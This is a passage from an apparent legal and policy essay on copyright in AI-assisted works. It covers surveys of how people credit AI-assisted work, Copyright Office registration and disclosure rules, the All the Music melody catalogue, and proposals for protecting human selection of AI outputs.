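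In the last row, the participant asks for a text and writes none of it. Participants regarded a colleague who wrote everything as the sole author, but thought they deserved an acknowledgement themselves when an AI wrote everything. The request was the same in both cases, so the extra credit came from the partner being an AI. Some participants said that a person has to start the work and answer for it. Others thought that human review stops an AI from counting as an equal author. The Beijing Internet Court reasoned similarly when it treated the user as the author partly because the AI generator could not be one.

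The scenarios were hypothetical, and addressing participants as "you" probably encouraged them to favour themselves. All the participants worked for one company, and nearly a third of them developed, designed or studied generative AI in their jobs.

In *Is AI-assisted Creativity an "Original Sin"?*, Kamper, Lin and Holyoak (2025) showed 235 students an image and then a second version that an artist had left unchanged, adjusted slightly in colour and contrast, or altered dramatically by hand. Students rated the creativity in the second version at an average of 1.12, 1.82 and 3.49 out of 5, respectively. These ratings hardly depended on whether students thought an AI or a person had made the first image. In a follow-up with 119 students, creativity ratings were slightly lower when students were told that the artist had spent 100 hours on the first image rather than ten.

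Kamper and colleagues conclude that the Copyright Office is out of step with the public because it treats the use of AI as a flaw that no later editing can remove. That misdescribes the Office, which was willing to consider Allen's Photoshop changes. The students' answers fit its approach fairly well, since the students also gave far more weight to large changes made by hand than to hours of work. The experiment also asked them to compare the second version with the first rather than to say who the author was, and that comparison almost guaranteed that the size of the change would dominate their answers.

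### Credit for oneself and for others

*Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2024) compared makers with observers through an online art contest with 432 participants. Of these, 264 made as many images as they liked with the image generator DALL-E 3, and each submitted one. The other 168 only judged. Judges could see every image and prompt behind a submission. The ten best entries won $25 each.

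Contestants who judged other people's entries agreed more strongly than the makers did that the maker was an author, by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. They also gave others more authorship than they claimed for their own entries. But makers scored their own images nearly two points out of ten higher than the judges did. Makers also rated their own creativity and effort higher than judges who hadn't used the generator did.

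Lima and colleagues suggest that makers were wary of authorship because it can bring liability. People may also notice what was left unspecified more in their own pictures than in someone else's. The makers' high opinion of the results is easier to explain. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) describes an "I designed it myself" effect, in which people value something more if they helped make it, and in this experiment a high score could also win money.

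The contestants made modest claims to authorship, whereas people in the postcard study signed postcards that they felt belonged to the AI. This difference may be due to how the studies asked about authorship. The postcard website had an empty box for a name, while the contest asked participants how far they agreed that they were an author, and asked the same about the AI, its developer and the artists whose work had trained it. People may overclaim when a form asks for one name and claim less when it lists everyone else involved. The contest also provides little evidence about heavy selection, because half the contestants made no more than two images.

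Personalising a model can increase the credit observers give its user without increasing the user's own sense of ownership. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, a study of 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore, participants generally gave users more credit for a beneficial text if the model had learned from the user's earlier writing. But the postcard writers with personalised models did not feel any more like owners. Observers may reasonably see the earlier writing as a contribution, while users may remember only pressing a button.

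### What public opinion can settle

These experiments don't establish who legally authored a picture. Copyright depends on where the expression came from, while participants in most of these studies judge how much someone contributed or say how the work feels to them. People also judge the same acts differently when a story calls the AI an artist, and copyright shouldn't depend on how a press release is worded. Epstein and colleagues say their results describe what people think, not who should be accountable.

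A complete record of the process would not settle the question either. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that such a record can show where an AI influenced a work, but whether that influence should reduce anyone's credit depends on the rules of the setting. Moruzzi (2026), in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, argues that copyright already has its own conception of an author as someone who acts intentionally, guides the result with some control, and expresses something to others. These conditions do not include feeling like an owner.

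Legislators may still want to know how much the law differs from what people expect. In the art contest, more than 60 per cent of participants thought the user should have rights in the image, and about half thought the artists whose work was in the training data should. Only about 9 per cent thought anyone should be free to use it commercially, though that is roughly the result when the Copyright Office finds no human author. A user who expects to have rights in such an image might sell it or build a business on it without realising that competitors can copy it.

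Opinions matter more directly for disclosure, because people often think less of those who admit to using AI. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites research in which disclosure reduced trust in the person and made them seem less competent. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* cites a finding that employees who use AI seem less competent and motivated than those who get help from other people. Someone who uses AI can therefore get more credit as the author, but less respect, than someone helped by a person.

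A voluntary label puts honest users at a disadvantage, since those who say nothing avoid the penalty. Several people surveyed by Wei and colleagues worried that a plain "made with AI" label would erase their work, and some were more willing to explain how they had used AI. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) similarly distinguishes disclosure, which may be a simple yes or no, from attribution, which specifies what the AI contributed and how much. A person who generated fifty pictures, kept one and repainted the sky loses less by explaining this than by using a label that also covers someone who typed a single word.

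## Whether works made by selection should be protected, and whether the rule can be enforced

Others often think less of people who use AI, which gives those people a reason to hide it. American copyright law gives them another. Someone who generates fifty pictures and keeps one gets no copyright in it if they disclose how they made it, but may get a registration certificate for the whole picture if they don't. One remedy would be for copyright to protect the choice itself.

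### The case for protection

Choosing well takes judgment. On Picbreeder, people's choices led to more varied pictures than random choices did, and someone who finds the one striking image among 2,496 gives the public something it would otherwise have missed. The U.S. Copyright Office opposes new rights in AI outputs, but its 2025 report suggests that a vast supply of them could make inspiring work harder to find. That concern supports rewarding people who choose, because those who are good at finding such work will matter more if it becomes harder to find. At present, they get no copyright for finding a single picture.

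These people may also need a financial return. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub told the Office that doubts about protection make works created with AI tools less commercially viable. A publisher has little reason to pay Jason Allen for his opera picture if rivals can print it for free. But copyright doesn't depend on effort, so a rule broad enough to protect the picture he spent 114 hours on might also protect one that took someone a minute of prompting and choosing. Edward Lee, who would require only a "bare minimum" of creativity, accepts that kind of result for images.

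Someone who spends a minute selecting an AI output doesn't seem to need copyright as a reward. Xiyin Tang and others told the Copyright Office that AI outputs cost so little to make that their producers can compete with imitators without copyright. This argument is weaker for a film that takes months to make, but its makers can already hold copyright in what they write, edit and arrange.

Elisa Shupe and other commenters argued that protection would help people with disabilities create. The US Copyright Office answered by citing a recording by the country singer Randy Travis, whose speech has been limited since a stroke. Another singer, James Dupré, performed the song, and an AI model trained on Travis's old recordings converted the performance into Travis's voice. The Office registered the recording because people had supplied the expression and used the model only to help realise it. That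 answer does not help someone who cannot hold a brush and can only describe pictures to a model and choose among the results.

One commenter also warned that cultural production would move to countries friendlier to AI. The Office saw no clear gap between countries in January 2025, but Chinese courts have since protected more AI images. The warning is still weak, because an American who meets the Chinese test can sue a copier in China, and a Chinese company gets no special protection in the United States.

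### The case against

The amount of music that people already generate with AI suggests that they need no further encouragement to do so. Universal Music estimated that there were 170 million AI-generated tracks, and such tracks have at times made up more than half of new uploads to Deezer. These figures don't show that people take much care over the music, however. Google told the Office that AI systems need no incentive to create, which is true but irrelevant because the reward would go to the user.

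The U.S. Copyright Office fears that a flood of cheap AI outputs will displace human work. It reasons that authors who cannot make a living will produce less, so protecting the outputs would defeat the purpose of copyright. But the flood of AI-generated music came while the Office was already refusing to protect such outputs, so refusing protection evidently does not prevent a flood.

Refusing to protect these works affects who profits. Songs without a human author don't qualify for the American blanket licence that pays songwriters for streams, although some people have tried to collect the money anyway. Film studios want exclusive rights, which gives them a reason to keep hiring writers. In other markets, refusal could hurt artists. A café that needs a picture of a lighthouse can use an unprotected AI-generated one for free instead of paying an illustrator. It is unclear which effect is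 larger.

Elmahjub's case against protection depends less on such forecasts. He treats the public domain, the material that anyone may use, as the default, so people who want to remove something from it must justify doing so. He considers three traditional justifications for copyright: it encourages people to create, people deserve the fruits of their labour, and a work expresses its maker's personality. He argues that all three fail for raw outputs because a model's probabilistic process comes between what a person intends and the form the work takes.

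This argument works better against prompting than against choosing. Someone who picks a finished picture has already seen it, so the generator's unpredictability matters less, and preferring one picture to another does express something about a person. But they can express that preference by publishing the picture, without the power copyright would give them to stop other people from using it.

Elmahjub also warns of enclosure, in which private claims take over material that would otherwise be free to use. A project to generate every possible melody suggests how far this could go.

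### Every possible melody

Damien Riehl, a lawyer and musician, and Noah Rubin, a programmer, wrote software that produces every melody of a given length. TechnoLlama's *Can someone copyright every possible melody* describes an early set of twelve-note melodies drawn from eight pitches. There are 8¹² of these, or about 68.7 billion. The software saved each one as a MIDI file, which lists the notes for a computer to play. In *All the Music*, Riehl now puts the catalogue at 471 billion melodies.

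The two men behind All the Music generated their catalogue of melodies to protect songwriters from lawsuits. American law allows two people to compose the same tune independently, but a court can find that the second copied the first subconsciously, as one did when George Harrison was sued over "My Sweet Lord". According to the project's *FAQs*, if machine-made melodies can have copyright, the project has dedicated its own to the public, and if they can't, because a melody is only mathematics, then nobody can own one.

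This leaves out a third possibility, that the files have no copyright because no human composed them. In that case, a songwriter who independently composes one of the tunes can still own it, since originality doesn't require novelty. A second songwriter might escape liability by proving that they took the tune from the catalogue, but hardly anyone writes songs that way. Huber (2026) similarly concludes in *Falling Flat* that the project neither frees existing melodies from copyright nor meaningfully reduces the risk of lawsuits.

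Riehl and Rubin's project is more useful as a test of the flooding argument. A rule that protects selection would not give them copyright in their catalogue of melodies, because they kept every result. The order of the files is mechanical, and using an ordinary scale is too obvious a choice to be creative. The British rule on "necessary arrangements" would carry a greater risk of flooding because it requires no selection, though the melodies might still fail the originality test.

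Suppose the law instead let people own any single melody they chose. Listening to each tune in the early set for five seconds would take more than 10,000 years. Specifying one particular tune takes up to 36 bits of information, the same as writing down twelve notes at three bits each. Choosing a tune from a complete catalogue is therefore much like composing it, whereas choosing one image from a grid of four supplies only 2 bits.

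Requiring human choice would therefore limit how much anyone could claim, as long as people obeyed the rule. But a company could have a model pick the million catchiest tunes and then say that its staff had chosen them, and nobody could detect the lie from the tunes alone. Even weak claims could frighten songwriters into paying, because defending a melody lawsuit costs $500,000 to $1 million, according to All the Music. The severity of the flooding problem would depend largely on whether anyone can check who chose the tunes.

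### What applicants disclose

The U.S. Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants submit and tell it. The Office learned of Allen's and Kristina Kashtanova's use of Midjourney through publicity, but most applicants attract no such attention. The Office says some applicants have named an AI tool in the work's title or acknowledgements without disclosing AI material.

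The Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025, and thousands by January 2026. In April 2026, Schliep (2026) reported more than 6,000 registrations in *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*. In May, Perlmutter (2026) told the Senate in *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* that there were more than 7,000.

That figure covers only works whose applicants disclaimed the AI material. It is less than half of 1 per cent of the applications the Office would normally have received since it issued its AI guidance in March 2023. Many of the other applicants presumably used no AI, or used it only in ways that need no disclaimer, but the count does not show how many concealed their use of it.

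### What a false application risks

Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, an error in an application defeats a registration in court only if the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, would have refused the application if she had known the truth. Before deciding, the court must ask the Register whether she would have refused it.

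The first condition became harder to prove in 2022. Unicolors, a fabric company, had registered 31 designs in one application without meeting a rule that they be published together. When it sued the clothing chain H&M for copying, H&M argued that the registration was invalid. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Unicolors, Inc. v. H&M Hennes & Mauritz, L. P.* (2022) that a mistake about the law can excuse an error in an application, just as a mistake about the facts can. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Holds Inaccuracy in a Copyright Registration Only Invalidates the Registration* (2022) notes that wilful blindness, meaning deliberately avoiding finding out, also counts as knowledge.

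A hobbyist who sincerely believes that choosing a picture made them its author might therefore keep the registration. They could still lose the lawsuit, because the copier can rebut the presumption of copyright by showing that a generator made the picture. Someone who read the Office's guidance and still didn't disclose the AI material would not have the excuse of a sincere mistake.

A single unedited output easily meets the second condition, because the Office would have refused to register it. A comic like Kashtanova's is a less clear case, because the Office would probably have asked for a disclaimer of the images and registered the rest. But the Office does refuse applicants who will not disclaim AI-generated material, as it refused Allen. Hiding that a comic's images are AI-generated is therefore not worth the risk, since an honest applicant can register the text and layout anyway.

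If a registration fails, the owner keeps the copyright in whatever they authored, but the owner of an American work needs a registration before suing for infringement. The owner may also lose the chance to claim statutory damages. Knowingly misstating a material fact in an application is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $2,500. The U.S. Copyright Office can cancel a registration, and it lets applicants correct an omission by filing a supplementary registration.

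These penalties mostly affect people who sue. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Filings Under Section 411* lists only 44 replies to courts under section 411(b) between July 2009 and April 2026. Outsiders have no formal procedure for challenging a registration at the Office. Someone who shows a registration certificate to a small website and demands $500 may never have to explain how they made the picture.

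Refusing copyright to people who only select images therefore rewards some who falsely claim to have drawn them. But if selection were protected, people could still lie by claiming to have spent a week choosing a picture. That lie may be harder to disprove, because the chosen picture carries no trace of the rejected ones.

### Records as proof

The examiner asked Allen for his prompts, the image he had accepted from Midjourney and a description of his later edits. Invoke's time-lapse video helped to get Kent Keirsey's image registered, and the Beijing Internet Court now expects claimants to document their process. Different records suit different claims:

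| Claim | Useful record | What it may not show |
|---|---|---|
| "I chose this output" | The rejected outputs, with dates | Whether a person compared them or software ranked them |
| "I edited it" | Versions from before and after each change | Whether the person or another AI tool made the change |
| "I arranged these" | The finished work and earlier layouts | Whether a model proposed the layout |
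| "I started from my own drawing" | A dated file of the drawing | Whether a generator made the drawing |

People can also invent records. Someone could ask a generator for rough sketches that look like earlier drafts of a picture it has already made. A log stored by the AI company is harder to fake than a folder on the applicant's own computer, but it doesn't prove who typed the prompts.

When cases depend on records, people who keep good ones have an advantage. Reed Smith's *DOJ files SCOTUS brief opposing Thaler's bid* advises clients to design workflows that record human selection and arrangement. A company with lawyers can do that, as can anyone whose software saves every version. A teenager who makes pictures on a phone and deletes the failures will have little evidence of their choices, even if they chose more carefully. The need for records is also hard on artists who, like Allen,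 want to keep their methods secret.

The rule could even burden people who used no AI. If an illustrator sues someone for copying a picture, the defendant may claim that an AI generated it. If the illustrator has registered the copyright, the defendant has to produce evidence for that claim. Without a registration, the illustrator may need old sketches to prove authorship. *My Own Three Hands* (Gates, Backman and colleagues, 2025) asks what evidence creators will need as AI tools spread into more of their work, and the answer may depend on records they did not know they had to keep.

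### A new test or a new right

Congress could write a test of human contribution into the Copyright Act. A minimum percentage would be simple to state, but it would treat 300 trivial word changes the same as a new 300-word opening. A test based on who determined the expression would be better, and is close to the one the U.S. Copyright Office already applies. The Office doubts that a statute could draw clearer lines, since each case depends on how the person made the work. Congress could at least settle whether detailed prompts count as human contribution, without waiting for courts to decide cases like Allen's.

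Some proposals would go further than protecting selection. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, suggested presuming that the owner of an AI system is the author of everything it generates. Under that rule, All the Music could claim its whole catalogue even if no one had listened to any of it.

Other commenters proposed a separate right outside copyright, with a shorter term. A Ukrainian law adopted in December 2022 created such a right, which lasts 25 years. The United States has special rights for semiconductor chip layouts and boat hull designs, but the Copyright Office thinks there is too little experience with them to draw lessons for AI. It agrees that Congress could consider a separate right for AI outputs, but sees no evidence that anyone needs the extra incentive.

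A right of perhaps two years against exact copying would meet some of the objections. It would have stopped the man in Australia who copied Allen's picture, while leaving everyone free to generate their own space-opera pictures. A fee for each work would deter mass claims without requiring proof of selection. At $10 each, the 68.7 billion melodies in the early set would cost $687 billion to register. But a fee would also burden people with little money, and the right would still reward people for pictures they might well have made anyway. The case for creating the right is weak without evidence that careful selectors are giving up because their work is unprotected.

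Changing the application form would be an easier way to discourage concealment. If the form asked every applicant directly whether a generator had produced any part of the work, someone who falsely answered no would find it much harder to claim an honest mistake under *Unicolors*. Perlmutter says the Office plans further guidance on disclaimers later in 2026.
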